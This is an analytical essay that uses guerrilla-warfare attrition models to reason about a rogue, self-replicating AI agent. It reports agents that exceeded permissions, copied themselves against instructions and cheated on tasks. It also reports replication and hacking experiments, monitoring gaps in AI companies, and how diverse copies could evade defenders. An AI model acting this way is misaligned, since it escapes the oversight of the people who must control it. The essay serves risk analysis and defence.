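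Suppose that 1,000 soldiers meet 100 equally effective insurgents. G² − I² stays at 990,000 throughout the fight, so when the last insurgent falls, about 995 soldiers (the square root of 990,000) remain, and the larger force has lost only about five. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also loses a smaller share of its strength to each enemy shot. Kress (2020) points out in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* that doubling a side's numbers quadruples its fighting strength, while doubling its effectiveness only doubles it. A force outnumbered ten to one would have to be a hundred times as effective as its enemy to draw.

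If neither side can see its targets, each side's fighting strength is proportional to its numbers, and bG − aI stays constant. This is a version of Lanchester's linear law.

### Deitchman's guerrilla model

In a guerrilla war, usually only one side can see. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, combined Lanchester's two laws to represent this. Guerrillas waiting in ambush aim at soldiers in the open, while the soldiers fire into an area where guerrillas might be. The fewer guerrillas there are in that area, the less often the soldiers hit one:

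dG/dt = −aI

dI/dt = −bGI

In this model, *b* is much smaller than before, because it measures how many insurgents one soldier hits per day *for each insurgent present*.

To find out who wins, we need a quantity that stays constant. As the battle proceeds, bG²/2 changes at the rate bG × (−aI), or −abGI. The quantity aI changes at the rate a × (−bGI), which is also −abGI. Since the two change at the same rate, the difference between them is constant:

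bG²/2 − aI = constant

If the government wins, it has troops left when *I* reaches zero, so the constant is positive. If the insurgents win, it is negative. The break-even point is where the constant equals zero, so with both numbers taken at the start of the battle,

G = √(2aI/b).

Suppose b = 0.00001, I = 100 and a = 0.1, which means each insurgent puts one soldier out of action every ten days. Then 2aI/b is 2,000,000, and the government needs about 1,414 troops to break even. If it sends 1,000, it loses them all and 50 insurgents survive. If it sends 2,000, it wins, but loses 586 soldiers to eliminate 100 insurgents.

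The value of *b* is tiny because the soldiers can't tell who the insurgents are, not because they are bad shots. *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies* (Kress, 2014) assumes that the insurgents hide in a population of size *P*, so a soldier who picks a target at random finds an insurgent with probability I/P. If each soldier hits *h* people per day, then b = h/P. With h = 0.1, the same effectiveness as the insurgents, the example describes 100 insurgents hiding among 10,000 people. The army loses all 1,000 of its soldiers, but it would win and lose only five if the insurgents fought in the open.

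Poor information can therefore cancel a tenfold advantage in numbers. *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* (Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman, 2009) gives the 2006 war in Lebanon as a real example. Israeli forces outnumbered Hezbollah's fighters by almost ten to one and had the weapons to destroy them, but couldn't find most of them. Rockets kept landing in northern Israel, and the paper calls the result mixed at best for Israel.

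However, the equation squares the government's troop numbers, which limits how much concealment can achieve. If the insurgents halve the soldiers' hit rate or hide among twice as many people, the government's break-even force rises by only about 41 percent, from 1,414 to 2,000. To offset a doubling of the government's troops, the insurgents would have to become four times as hard to hit.

Breaking even is also a low standard. In the example, the government would need about 10,000 troops to reduce its losses to one soldier per insurgent. This fits Deitchman's conclusion that the high ratios of troops to guerrillas in successful campaigns are very hard to reduce.

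Most of the soldiers' difficulty in the example comes from their low hit rate at the start, when only one person in a hundred is an insurgent, and the rest comes from the search getting harder as the number of insurgents falls. The government would need 100 troops to break even if it could see every insurgent, and 1,000 if the hit rate stayed at its starting level. Because the hit rate drops, it needs 1,414.

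### How much information is enough

Kaplan and his co-authors extend Deitchman's model to cover partial information. They let p(I) be the probability that a shot finds an insurgent when *I* insurgents remain. The government then breaks even when

G² = (2a/h) × ∫ I/p(I) dI,

where the integral runs from zero to the starting number of insurgents. Intelligence might direct a share *μ* of the soldiers' fire at actual insurgents while the rest falls at random, so that p(I) = μ + (1 − μ)I/P. The table applies this to the 100 insurgents hiding among 10,000 people.

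| Share of fire that intelligence directs (μ) | Troops needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,414 |
| 1% | 785 |
| 10% | 307 |
| 50% | 141 |
| 100% | 100 |

A force of 1,000 troops can win by aiming just one shot in a hundred. Further improvements help less. Raising the share of aimed shots from 50 to 100 percent saves only 41 soldiers. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021) similarly find in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* that more units and better weapons are preferable to better targeting unless targeting is poor.

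In his 2020 review, Kress reports much smaller gains from information. With μ at 10 percent, the government needs a kill rate about 65 percent higher than it would with perfect information. With μ at 50 percent, it needs a rate less than 25 percent higher. But this version of the model assumes that soldiers start the battle hitting insurgents at their full rate, however good their information is, and that information only keeps the rate from falling later. It suits an enemy who is fairly easy to find at first, and it understates the value of information against one hidden in a large crowd.

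Kaplan and colleagues find that insurgents should gather in one stronghold if the government knows exactly where each fighter is, but should usually spread out if it does not. In Deitchman's model, 25 insurgents in a village of 10,000 people require 707 government troops. Four such villages require 2,828 troops, twice as many as if all 100 insurgents were in one village. This assumes that the government attacks each village with a separate force. If one force could clear the villages in turn, spreading out would help the insurgents much less.

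### When force creates new insurgents

So far, shots that miss the insurgents have cost the government only time. Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, let them land on civilians, some of whose relatives and neighbours then join the insurgency. The government also receives *r* new troops per day, and each civilian casualty produces *θ* recruits for the insurgents. Kress's 2020 review gives the equations, which in the notation above are

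dG/dt = r − aI

dI/dt = −hG[μ + (1 − μ)I/P] + θhG(1 − μ)(1 − I/P).

The first part of the second equation is the number of insurgents the soldiers hit per day. The second part is the number of civilians they hit, multiplied by the recruits each casualty produces.

Suppose that intelligence directs 10 percent of the soldiers' fire (μ = 0.1) and that every four civilian casualties produce one recruit (θ = 0.25). While insurgents are a tiny part of the population, 1,000 hits remove about 100 insurgents and harm about 900 civilians, which produces about 225 recruits, so the insurgency grows by about 125. If the government sends twice as many soldiers, they make 2,000 hits in the same time and the insurgency grows by about 250. Extra troops increase losses and recruits by the same factor, so they affect how fast the insurgency grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens. In this model,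 force alone therefore can't eradicate an insurgency.

Better intelligence can change the direction. The insurgency shrinks at every size if

μ > θ/(1 + θ),

which with θ = 0.25 means more than 20 percent. The government then wins unless the insurgents start with enough fighters to destroy its army first. If μ is below 20 percent, the insurgency moves towards a fixed size, at which random fire hits enough insurgents to cancel out the recruits. With μ at 10 percent, that size is about 1,111 insurgents in a population of 10,000. The government can contain them there only if it receives more than 111 new soldiers per day, and otherwise it loses. With μ at 19 percent, there are only about 123 insurgents, and a little over 12 new soldiers per day are enough. So better intelligence can make an insurgency much easier to live with even when it isn't good enough to end it.

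Kress and Szechtman reach a more pessimistic result by assuming that intelligence gets worse as the insurgency shrinks, because a small group gives soldiers less to find. Once few insurgents remain, the soldiers mostly hit civilians, recruits outnumber losses and the insurgency recovers. The government can contain it but never physically eradicate it. Kress's 2020 review allows an exception if the government adds troops at least as fast as the insurgents remove them. Its army then keeps growing and destroys the insurgents, but does huge harm to civilians. This seems to require that a larger army also has better intelligence, or that the supply of recruits runs out, because otherwise more troops would only produce more recruits.

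Governments won about two-thirds of the guerrilla civil wars that Balcells and Kalyvas studied, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the claim that force can't eradicate an insurgency. But governments rarely need to remove the last insurgent, because movements surrender, split or accept an amnesty long before then. The number of recruits per casualty also varies, and the fall in attacks from shelled Chechen villages suggests that it can be close to zero where insurgents can't protect those who join them. However, the Iraqi evidence suggests that harming civilians also reduces tips and therefore μ, an effect the equations leave out.

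In his 2014 article, Kress wrote that recent insurgencies such as those in Afghanistan and Syria had confirmed the prediction of containment. The Taliban took Kabul seven years later, and Syrian rebels took Damascus in December 2024. The model can account for such defeats. A government loses once its reinforcements fall below the number needed to contain the insurgents, and the Afghan government had just lost its American troops. So years of stalemate were weak evidence that the government could contain the insurgents indefinitely.

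### Omissions and tests

Schaffer (1967), in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, warned that such models could not predict the outcome of an insurgency because they leave out its political and social side. For example, in Deitchman's equations, 2,000 soldiers keep fighting after 586 have fallen, when a real government might have withdrawn. Schaffer added surrender and desertion, but these describe what soldiers do under fire, not what voters or ministers decide. He thought the models were better suited to smaller jobs, such as checking whether reported casualties were credible.

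The equations also include no sanctuary where insurgents are beyond the reach of government fire, so the Greek communists' retreats into Yugoslavia would not affect the result. And because *a*, *b* and *h* are constants, the equations assume that neither side learns. In a long war, soldiers get better at recognising insurgents and insurgents get better at hiding, and the balance between the two could matter more than either side's starting numbers.

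Evidence from battles gives the simple laws little support. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, analysed sixty land engagements from the Second World War and discussed an earlier fit by Willard that matched neither the square law nor the linear law. Hartley and Kruse, in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, favour a mixed law over any pure one. Part of the difficulty is that the equations always give the same winner for the same starting numbers, whereas weather, misjudgement and luck affect real battles, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out. The guerrilla versions are even harder to test, because an analyst would need regular counts of people whom the government can't find.

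The exact figure of 1,414 troops is not very reliable, but the more general results depend less on the details. Troops who can't identify their targets waste most of their strength, and a little good information can be worth hundreds of soldiers.

### The same terms for a rogue AI agent

The following is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for a rogue AI agent. Let *I* be the number of running copies, *P* the number of machines they could be on, and *G* the defenders' capacity to search. Defenders' actions are aimed when they delete an identified copy or disconnect its machine, and unaimed when they inspect machines at random or reset every password in an organisation. Most of the agent's actions against defenders would be aimed, because companies and government agencies don't hide who they are.

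The comparison first fails at *a*, the rate at which the weak side removes its opponents. An agent that copies itself and hides doesn't put any defenders out of action, although it might disable some of their tools or waste their time. If *a* is zero, the break-even force is zero too, so even a small team of defenders would eventually beat an agent that made no new copies. The important question is then how long the search takes.

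If 100 copies of an agent are hidden among a million machines, and defenders inspect 10,000 machines a day at random without ever missing a copy, they find about 1 percent of the remaining copies each day. They find half of the copies in 69 days, but need about 460 days to get down to one copy and, on average, another 100 to find that one. Doubling the number of daily inspections only halves these times. In Deitchman's model, larger forces gain an additional advantage because more of their soldiers survive to keep firing, but these defenders have no losses to reduce.

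If tips or computer records led the defenders to one additional copy each day, the search would take about 69 days instead of 560. Kress and Szechtman would object that tips become rarer as the enemy shrinks, and a few quiet copies would leave fewer traces than a hundred busy ones. But copies of the same program probably resemble one another more than guerrillas do, so each one found could make the next easier to recognise.

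Unaimed action also works differently on computers. An artillery shell hits a small part of an area, and the next may land in the same place. Defenders can keep a list of the machines they have inspected to avoid repeats, so if the copies stayed where they were, defenders could check all million machines in 100 days. They can also send a security update to a large share of the machines at once. Neither measure reaches machines outside the defenders' control. Those machines give an agent a sanctuary, which the equations leave out, just as they leave out an insurgent's.

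The recruitment term, *θ*, fits a rogue agent worst of all. When defenders wipe a machine by mistake, it doesn't turn into a copy of the agent. Its owner might become less willing to help the defenders, but that doesn't add copies. If *θ* is zero, any steady amount of intelligence makes *I* shrink, so Kress and Szechtman's explanation for why force fails does not apply. An agent would replace its losses mainly by copying itself, which depends on access to compute rather than on anger at the defenders.

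The advantage of spreading out may carry over better. If an agent had a few copies in each of many organisations, each with its own security team, every team would have to search its own machines for a handful of targets. The model's assumption that forces can't move from one stronghold to the next would then be roughly right. The assumption would fail if the first team to find a copy told the others what to look for, since information, unlike troops, can be used in many places at once.

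## Replacing losses: recruits and copies

Defenders who remove one copy of an agent each day make progress only if the agent starts fewer than one new copy a day. American commanders had the same problem in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland hoped to reach what he called the crossover point, where his forces killed or captured communist troops faster than the communists could replace them. His forces never clearly reached it. Around 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age every year, and the communists started most of the fighting, so they could reduce their losses by fighting less.

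### How insurgents replace fighters and supplies

In Kress and Szechtman's equations, recruits appear only when government fire hits civilians, but people join insurgencies for many other reasons. Some believe in the cause, some want pay, and some follow a brother or a friend. Others are forced to join, as when the Viet Cong conscripted villagers in places they controlled. Nearly all recruits come from people the insurgents can reach, so an insurgency that loses access to its villages loses replacements as well as information.

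Insurgents also get many of their supplies locally. They tax farmers and traders, take food, and capture weapons from the army. Local supplies rarely include tanks or aircraft, but no foreign sponsor can cut them off. In Lawrence's data, insurgents who relied mainly on local resources won only slightly less often than those with foreign help.

Replacing people is slow and risky. A recruit takes at least fifteen years to grow up and months to train, and may turn out to be an informer. Replacements may also be less useful than the people they replace. The Viet Cong lost so many southern fighters in the Tet Offensive of 1968 that North Vietnamese soldiers later filled many Viet Cong units. The communists kept up their numbers but lost people who knew the villages.

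### Killing and capturing leaders

Leaders should be even harder to replace, since few people have their experience or following. Governments therefore try hard to kill or capture them. Researchers call this decapitation, and they disagree about how well it works.

The political scientist Jenna Jordan's 2009 article *When Heads Roll* examined 298 incidents in which governments targeted the leaders of terrorist groups, and she was sceptical of the tactic (University of Chicago Magazine, *Rethinking the rolling heads*). Of the groups that lost a leader, 53 percent fell apart (The Dish, *Cutting The Head Off The Snake*, 2011). But 70 percent of the groups that kept their leaders fell apart too, and removing leaders looked more counterproductive the older the group was. Jordan also warned that groups that survive may become more lethal under younger and more radical leaders (The Wilson Quarterly,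 2010).

These percentages probably make decapitation look less effective than it is. The longer a group lasts, the more chances the government has to catch its leader, so a group that collapses in its first year usually counts among those that kept their leaders. Long-lived groups would therefore be overrepresented among those that lost a leader, even if the loss always did harm.

In *Does Decapitation Work?*, Johnston (2012) tried to get around such problems by comparing successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders. His sample of 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003 included 118 attempts, of which 46 succeeded. He argues that success depends largely on luck. For example, during an American expedition into Mexico in 1916, infiltrators poisoned the coffee of the rebel leader Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and became only mildly ill. If luck decides the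 outcome, the campaigns in which an attempt failed show what would have happened in the others had the leader escaped. As a check, Johnston compared conditions in the year before each attempt. The two groups were similar in national income, type of government, army size and terrain, and differed noticeably only in the country's population.

Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt to kill or capture an insurgent leader than in the year of a failed one, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. These effects are large, since only about 9 percent of the campaigns in Johnston's data ended in any given year, and governments won about 5 percent. Sri Lanka captured Rohana Wijeweera, leader of the communist JVP, during both of the group's uprisings, which began in 1971 and 1987. Both times his subordinates failed to carry out the operations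 he had planned, and the army soon defeated them. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, Johnston found little evidence of violent retaliation.

Reviewing Johnston's article in *Article Review 15* (2012), Jordan objects that a test of decapitation needs groups that never lost a leader, and that groups which survived a failed attempt may have lost leaders at other times. She adds that his data stop in 2003 and so omit many later cases where the group carried on. Johnston concedes that his comparison shows only that success is better for the government than failure. A failed attempt might help the insurgents, in which case part of the 32 points reflects the harm that failed attempts do to the government.

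Another study, by Bryan Price, covers 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008 and finds that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. But only about 30 percent ended within two years of the loss, as Jordan notes, and other causes could explain a collapse ten years later. Price also found that the effect shrinks as groups age and may eventually disappear, which he thinks explains the mixed record. Jordan puts the threshold at about twenty years in both his results and her own.

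Decapitation therefore seems to help governments, mostly against young groups and seldom by itself. Even Johnston denies that it is a "silver bullet", and *Killing Terrorist Leaders Is No Silver Bullet* (Clarke, 2021), a review of Jordan's later book, uses the same phrase.

### Hierarchies and cells

Older groups have usually replaced leaders before and have rules for doing it. Written procedures make a group less dependent on any one person. Jordan cites al-Qaeda in Iraq, which kept bureaucratic records even though an enemy could capture them. A loose network of cells also reduces this dependence. In Jordan's case studies, groups that were already decentralised better withstood the loss of their top leaders.

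Johnston doubts that decentralisation makes a group stronger. Cells that barely know one another have trouble moving people and messages safely, so they struggle to organise the large, sustained attacks that threaten a government. He and Jordan can both be right, because surviving and winning call for different kinds of organisation. The movements that took power in China, Vietnam and Cuba had central leaders who could concentrate their fighters and decide when to attack. Such a movement is more likely to win than scattered cells, but the government can also weaken it by capturing or killing its leaders. In Peru, Abimael Guzmán built the Shining Path into a serious contender for power, and his capture in 1992 crippled it.

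Captured leaders can also reveal information about their group. Italian police used information from leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, to dismantle what remained of it. Groups divide themselves into cells partly to limit how much any one prisoner can reveal.

### What a copy needs

A rogue AI agent could replace its losses without raising, training or persuading anyone. A copy of its weights has the same skills as soon as it starts running, and the same plans if it also has the agent's notes. Any copy could take over from any other. But the copies might still depend on a single bank account or coordinating machine, and losing that would be much like losing a leader.

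Transferring a model's weights is easier than getting the hardware to run it. A model with 27 billion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, is a 54-gigabyte file that takes about seven minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. It can run on one data-centre processor. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 125 H100 processors just to hold its weights. An agent with 1,000 stolen H100s could run no more than eight separate installations of that model, though each could run many copies of the agent at once.

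Insurgents replace their losses with people who would be alive anyway. A recruit often has a hiding place and relatives who will feed him, and sometimes brings a rifle. A new copy of an AI agent brings no resources, and it needs a processor, electricity and someone to pay for both. The agent also has to compete for chips with companies that already want them.

### The 2024 debate over rogue replication

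In 2024 METR, the research organisation that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, gave this danger its usual name, "rogue replication". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR's analysis treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The concern is that a copy that can earn or steal more than it costs to run can pay for another, so the number of copies can grow without human help.

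Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people worried about AI were neglecting this threat. "Adaptation" here means an agent's ability to adjust to whatever people do to stop it. He considered openly released models a severe danger and wanted a non-proliferation treaty before models became capable enough to replicate.

One participant in the discussion of Segerie's post said that insurgent groups and hacker networks had proved very hard to eliminate, even when governments spent heavily on the task. The participant concluded only that rogue agents of roughly human ability might also survive a concerted effort to shut them all down, and did not expect such agents to obtain even 5 percent of the world's AI processors.

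Critics replied that the agents would constantly be fighting off countermeasures while trying to keep pace with AI companies that had vastly more compute. Governments might fail to stop an agent from committing crimes, but they could more easily stop it from spending the proceeds on large amounts of compute. The agents would also become more visible as they did more work. Defenders of the insurgency comparison answered that many suitable processors were already privately owned and untracked, though they agreed that governments could limit the agents' scale. One critic of Segerie's post thought replication mattered more as a benchmark of model capabilities than as a threat.

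One side was mostly arguing about whether some copies would survive, and the other about how many there could be. The record of insurgencies only partly supports the claim that some would survive. Insurgencies are hard to eliminate largely because the population keeps supplying people, and an agent has no equivalent unless it can keep obtaining processors. A group that is hard to eliminate can also still lose, as most guerrillas in civil wars do.

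Two leading AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first listed it among the capabilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and had dropped it from those thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

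### What the replication tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided replication into separate skills in a 2025 benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere and keeping the installation running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 types of task, by a generous measure that counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in only 7 percent of its attempts would score about 50 percent by this measure. At that success rate, an agent with one try at each of four steps would complete all four about once in 42,000 runs. Air and colleagues point out that the benchmark never tested the skills together.

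Most of these tests ask a model to replicate, so they measure whether it can but provide little evidence about whether it would. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave no such instruction. They put agents based on 21 models in charge of an online service in a realistic imitation of a company's computer cluster. When demand rose, an agent could restore the service by starting more copies of itself. The researchers counted how often agents started more copies than the task required.

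More than half the agents showed a marked tendency to start too many copies. In ten trials, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b started 66 copies and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 started 20, although both completed the task every time. OpenAI's GPT-4o started 38 but went over the limit in only one trial, so it must have started at least 20 in that trial. An agent that usually stays within the limit can therefore still start many copies at once.

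Forbidding the agents to use the cluster's resources reduced self-copying in some models but barely affected others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20 percent of trials, down from 90 percent. Qwen3-32b still copied itself in 90 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial, though it never made more copies than the task needed.

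However, engineers routinely add copies of a program to handle heavy traffic. The agents did this with ordinary administrative tools on machines they had been given, and nobody was trying to stop them. Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of poor judgement about resources and disregard for instructions than of an attempt to escape. They still matter, because an agent that is only doing its job could create a rogue deployment by copying itself carelessly.

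In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the American non-profit Palisade Research published a test that combined hacking and replication. They told an agent to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
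| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent took nine months, and developers have released stronger models since. But the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights, which are public, because they had no access to their own. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Some models also refused often, with Qwen3.5-122B declining in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82.

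Some of the copies made further copies. In one experiment, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. Copies of it then reached machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Such chains usually failed. In separate tests, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. With one try at each step, it would produce three successive copies about once in a thousand attempts, though an agent that could retry would do better.

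The successful chain produced a copy roughly every 54 minutes. If every copy kept up that pace, the number would double each time and exceed the number of AI processors in the world within a day. A real agent would therefore be limited by the supply of vulnerable machines it could reach with suitable processors, rather than by how fast it could copy itself. Air and colleagues provided such machines, each with one easy flaw and no defences. They didn't test whether a copy could survive once the machine's owner started looking for it.

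### What METR found inside AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined agents that already had good hardware because they worked inside the companies that built them. It covers February and March 2026 and draws on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or built one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

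One METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found gaps that would have allowed enough unwatched computing to run roughly one copy of an existing frontier model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). He expected the company to catch an agent that tried to achieve anything significant within days, or at most weeks. Agents could write software that would take a person days or weeks, but they made obvious mistakes when they tried to go unnoticed. Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance when asked to tell good plans for defeating its monitoring from bad ones.

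METR also had in mind an agent with a modest motive, one that wanted extra compute to finish a hard task. Agents facing such tasks routinely cheated or exceeded their permissions to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

Earning money was another weakness. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could. In four runs it made nothing. An agent that cannot earn its running costs has to steal compute or use its host's, so this result is strong evidence against rapid growth outside a company, at least for the models of early 2026.

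Less than two months after METR published the Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in far larger numbers than in a minimal deployment. OpenAI was not investigating its own agents at the time, so the attack is consistent with METR's conclusion. It suggests that the ability to survive an active investigation matters less when no investigation is under way. METR planned a second round of tests with the companies for later in 2026.

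### When copies outpace removals

Whether an agent's numbers grow depends on how fast it makes copies and how long each one lasts. Let *N* be the number of copies, *c* the number of new copies that each existing copy makes per day, and *L* the average number of days before defenders remove a copy. They then remove a fraction 1/L of the copies each day, and

dN/dt = (c − 1/L) × N.

A copy makes *cL* other copies in its lifetime on average, so the number of copies grows if *cL* is greater than 1. Epidemiologists use the same test to tell whether a disease will spread.

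Suppose each copy makes 0.1 new copies a day, so the number of copies would grow by 10 percent a day if defenders did nothing. The table shows how the outcome depends on how fast defenders act.

| Average days before removal | Copies made per lifetime | What happens to the number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves every 7 days |
| 8 | 0.8 | Halves every 28 days |
| 10 | 1 | Stays level |
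| 20 | 2 | Doubles every 14 days |
| 40 | 4 | Doubles every 9 days |

If defenders cut the average lifetime of a copy from 20 days to 8, the number of copies shrinks instead of growing steadily. Cutting it from 40 days to 20 only slows the growth, so a large improvement in detection can look like a failure until copies are removed faster than they are made. An agent whose copies lasted 40 days instead of 20 would gain fairly little, because the number of copies would take a week to double even if defenders removed none.

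Early removals matter most. At a doubling time of 14 days, one copy that escapes notice becomes 32 after ten weeks. But a single copy is fragile, since defenders may find it before it has made any others. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, the chance that the line started by one copy eventually dies out is 1/(cL), or 50 percent when copies last 20 days. Starting with ten copies lowers that chance to about one in a thousand.

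None of this growth can outlast the supply of hardware. Suppose the agent can reach *K* suitable machines, each able to hold one copy, and that copying becomes harder as they fill up:

dN/dt = cN × (1 − N/K) − N/L.

The number of copies then settles at

K × (1 − 1/(cL)).

With 1,000 machines within reach and copies that last an average of 20 days, the agent levels off at 500 copies. Defenders could halve that number by securing half of the machines, or reduce it to 200 by shortening the average lifetime to 12.5 days. If they repair each machine after wiping it, so the agent cannot reuse it, *K* falls with every removal and the agent gradually runs out of machines to run on.

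In the 2024 exchange, the critics were in effect predicting a small *K*, and the other side a long *L*. Both could be right, in which case the agent would survive in small numbers. Nobody has measured *c*, *K* or *L* for an agent at large, so the figures here are only examples. Experiments by Air and colleagues show that *c* could be very high for a short time if easy targets were plentiful, and METR's suggest that *L* would be short inside a company that was looking for the agent.

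An insurgency recruits from the population, so one with 100 fighters and a sympathetic province may recruit faster than one with 1,000 fighters and no popular support. Killing half its fighters need not slow recruitment. An agent's new copies are made by its existing ones, so each removal reduces future growth as well as present numbers. The agent is therefore in a weaker position than the Viet Cong when it comes to replacing losses.

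### Identical copies can all fail together

The figures so far assume that defenders find copies one at a time, and that finding one does not help them find another. Copies of the same program are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose an agent has ten copies and each has a 50 percent chance of being found this month. The chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand if the detections are independent, but one in two if detection depends entirely on a trait they all share.

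Insurgent cells, like the scattered groups that revived the rebellion in southern Thailand, have different members, habits and hiding places. Police who break one cell therefore learn little about the others unless a prisoner knows them, as the leaders of the Red Brigades did. A captured copy of a rogue AI resembles such a leader because it contains the weights that every other copy uses, along with whatever notes and plans it carried when it was made.

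Defenders may not need to capture a copy to study the agent. If it runs on a public model, or on one whose developer is helping with the search, they can run the same model thousands of times under controlled conditions and observe what it tends to do. No army could rehearse against exact duplicates of its enemy's commanders. But the agent's rogue behavior could come partly from its instructions or memory, in which case the duplicates would behave like it only if defenders could guess or recover those.

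Defenders can defeat even a fast-growing agent by finding a trait its copies share. Suppose the copies double every 14 days, and every two months defenders discover a trait that lets them remove 99 percent of the copies. The number of copies grows about twentyfold between discoveries, then falls to a hundredth, so it shrinks by about four-fifths every two months. It will keep shrinking unless discoveries are at least about 93 days apart. Small populations are in more danger than this suggests. If each of 100 copies independently has a 99 percent chance of removal, there is about a 37 percent chance that none survives.

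An agent could reduce this danger if its copies came to differ from one another. How much that would help depends on how quickly the defenders could discover each version's trait. If there were four versions with nothing in common, and the defenders could make only one discovery every two months in total, each version would suffer a loss once every eight months on average and would more than recover between losses. If they could discover each version's trait as easily as they had discovered the first, every version would shrink as before, and variety would only spread the losses out.

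Real differences between copies would probably be hard to achieve. Copies that use different tactics still share weights, so they may share habits they don't notice. In the replication tests, agents exploited several kinds of flaw without being told how, which shows some ability to adapt to an obstacle. But an undefended server does not change in response to the agent, and METR found agents much weaker at anticipating an opponent. Switching to another model or retraining would change more, but it would take compute and skill and might alter the copies' goals. Copies with different goals might stop cooperating or report one another.

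Defenders have a similar problem. AI companies mostly use their own models to monitor their agents, and many organisations buy the same security software. An agent that found a weakness in one of these systems could exploit it in all the others until someone fixed it.

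## How a weak side gets from survival to victory

A weak side that replaces its losses can fight for decades and gain nothing. *It Takes Two*, a study of how rebel groups compare with the governments they fight, argues that rebels on a country's periphery can be too hard to defeat but too weak to win concessions. Henry Kissinger's 1969 claim that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose" is true only when the strong side can tolerate defeat. Otherwise, the weak side has to grow until it can win in open battle, or wait for its opponent to collapse.

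### Why strong sides give up

The insurgents in Algeria and Vietnam could not invade France or the United States, and *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) bases its explanation of their victories on this fact. The insurgents were fighting for survival and could ask almost anything of their supporters, while the strong side's survival was never in question. Mack calls such a war "total" for the weak side and "limited" for the strong one.

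The strong side always had more soldiers it could send, but in the United States and France, politics at home limited the war effort. At its peak in 1968, the American force in Vietnam was about 0.25 percent of the American population. Only 3 percent of France's troops in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, yet losing that battle left the French government unable to continue the war.

A limited war competes with other policies for money and attention. As the burden of the war grows, the people who bear it see no threat that would justify it. Soldiers become less willing to risk their lives, and the public questions the army's methods more. Opponents of the war gain strength until the government can no longer send reinforcements. After the Tet Offensive of 1968, American commanders could claim victory by body count, but Washington refused their request for another 200,000 men.

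The fighting makes this worse. An army can either spread out to hold territory and be weak everywhere, or concentrate and leave places unguarded. More troops would solve the problem, but they would also add to the burden at home.

Mack expects strong sides to hold out when they have more at stake. The Soviet Union crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, partly because it feared that a successful revolt would spread to its other satellites. Settlers have even more to lose. Mack predicted that settlers who broke with their mother country, as white Rhodesians had done in 1965, would fight with almost no restraint and could be harder to beat than a great power. The Rhodesians fought for years but lost power in 1980, which shows that high stakes can keep a government from giving up early without guaranteeing that it wins.

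### Arreguín-Toft's objections

Arreguín-Toft, who wanted to replace this theory with his own, raises three objections to it. The first is that a state's power is a poor guide to how much it has at stake in a war. Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that its empire depended on India, and that it had to hold the Cape Colony to protect the sea route there. A state may also come to care more about a war once it is fighting.

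He also objects that political pressure takes time to build, and that low stakes don't explain why some wars last long enough for it to matter. Mack answers that guerrilla strategy prolongs wars, but weak sides don't always use it, and some guerrillas lose quickly. Finally, if a gap in power produces a gap in resolve, weak sides facing similar gaps in power should have won equally often in every period, but their share of victories has risen since 1800.
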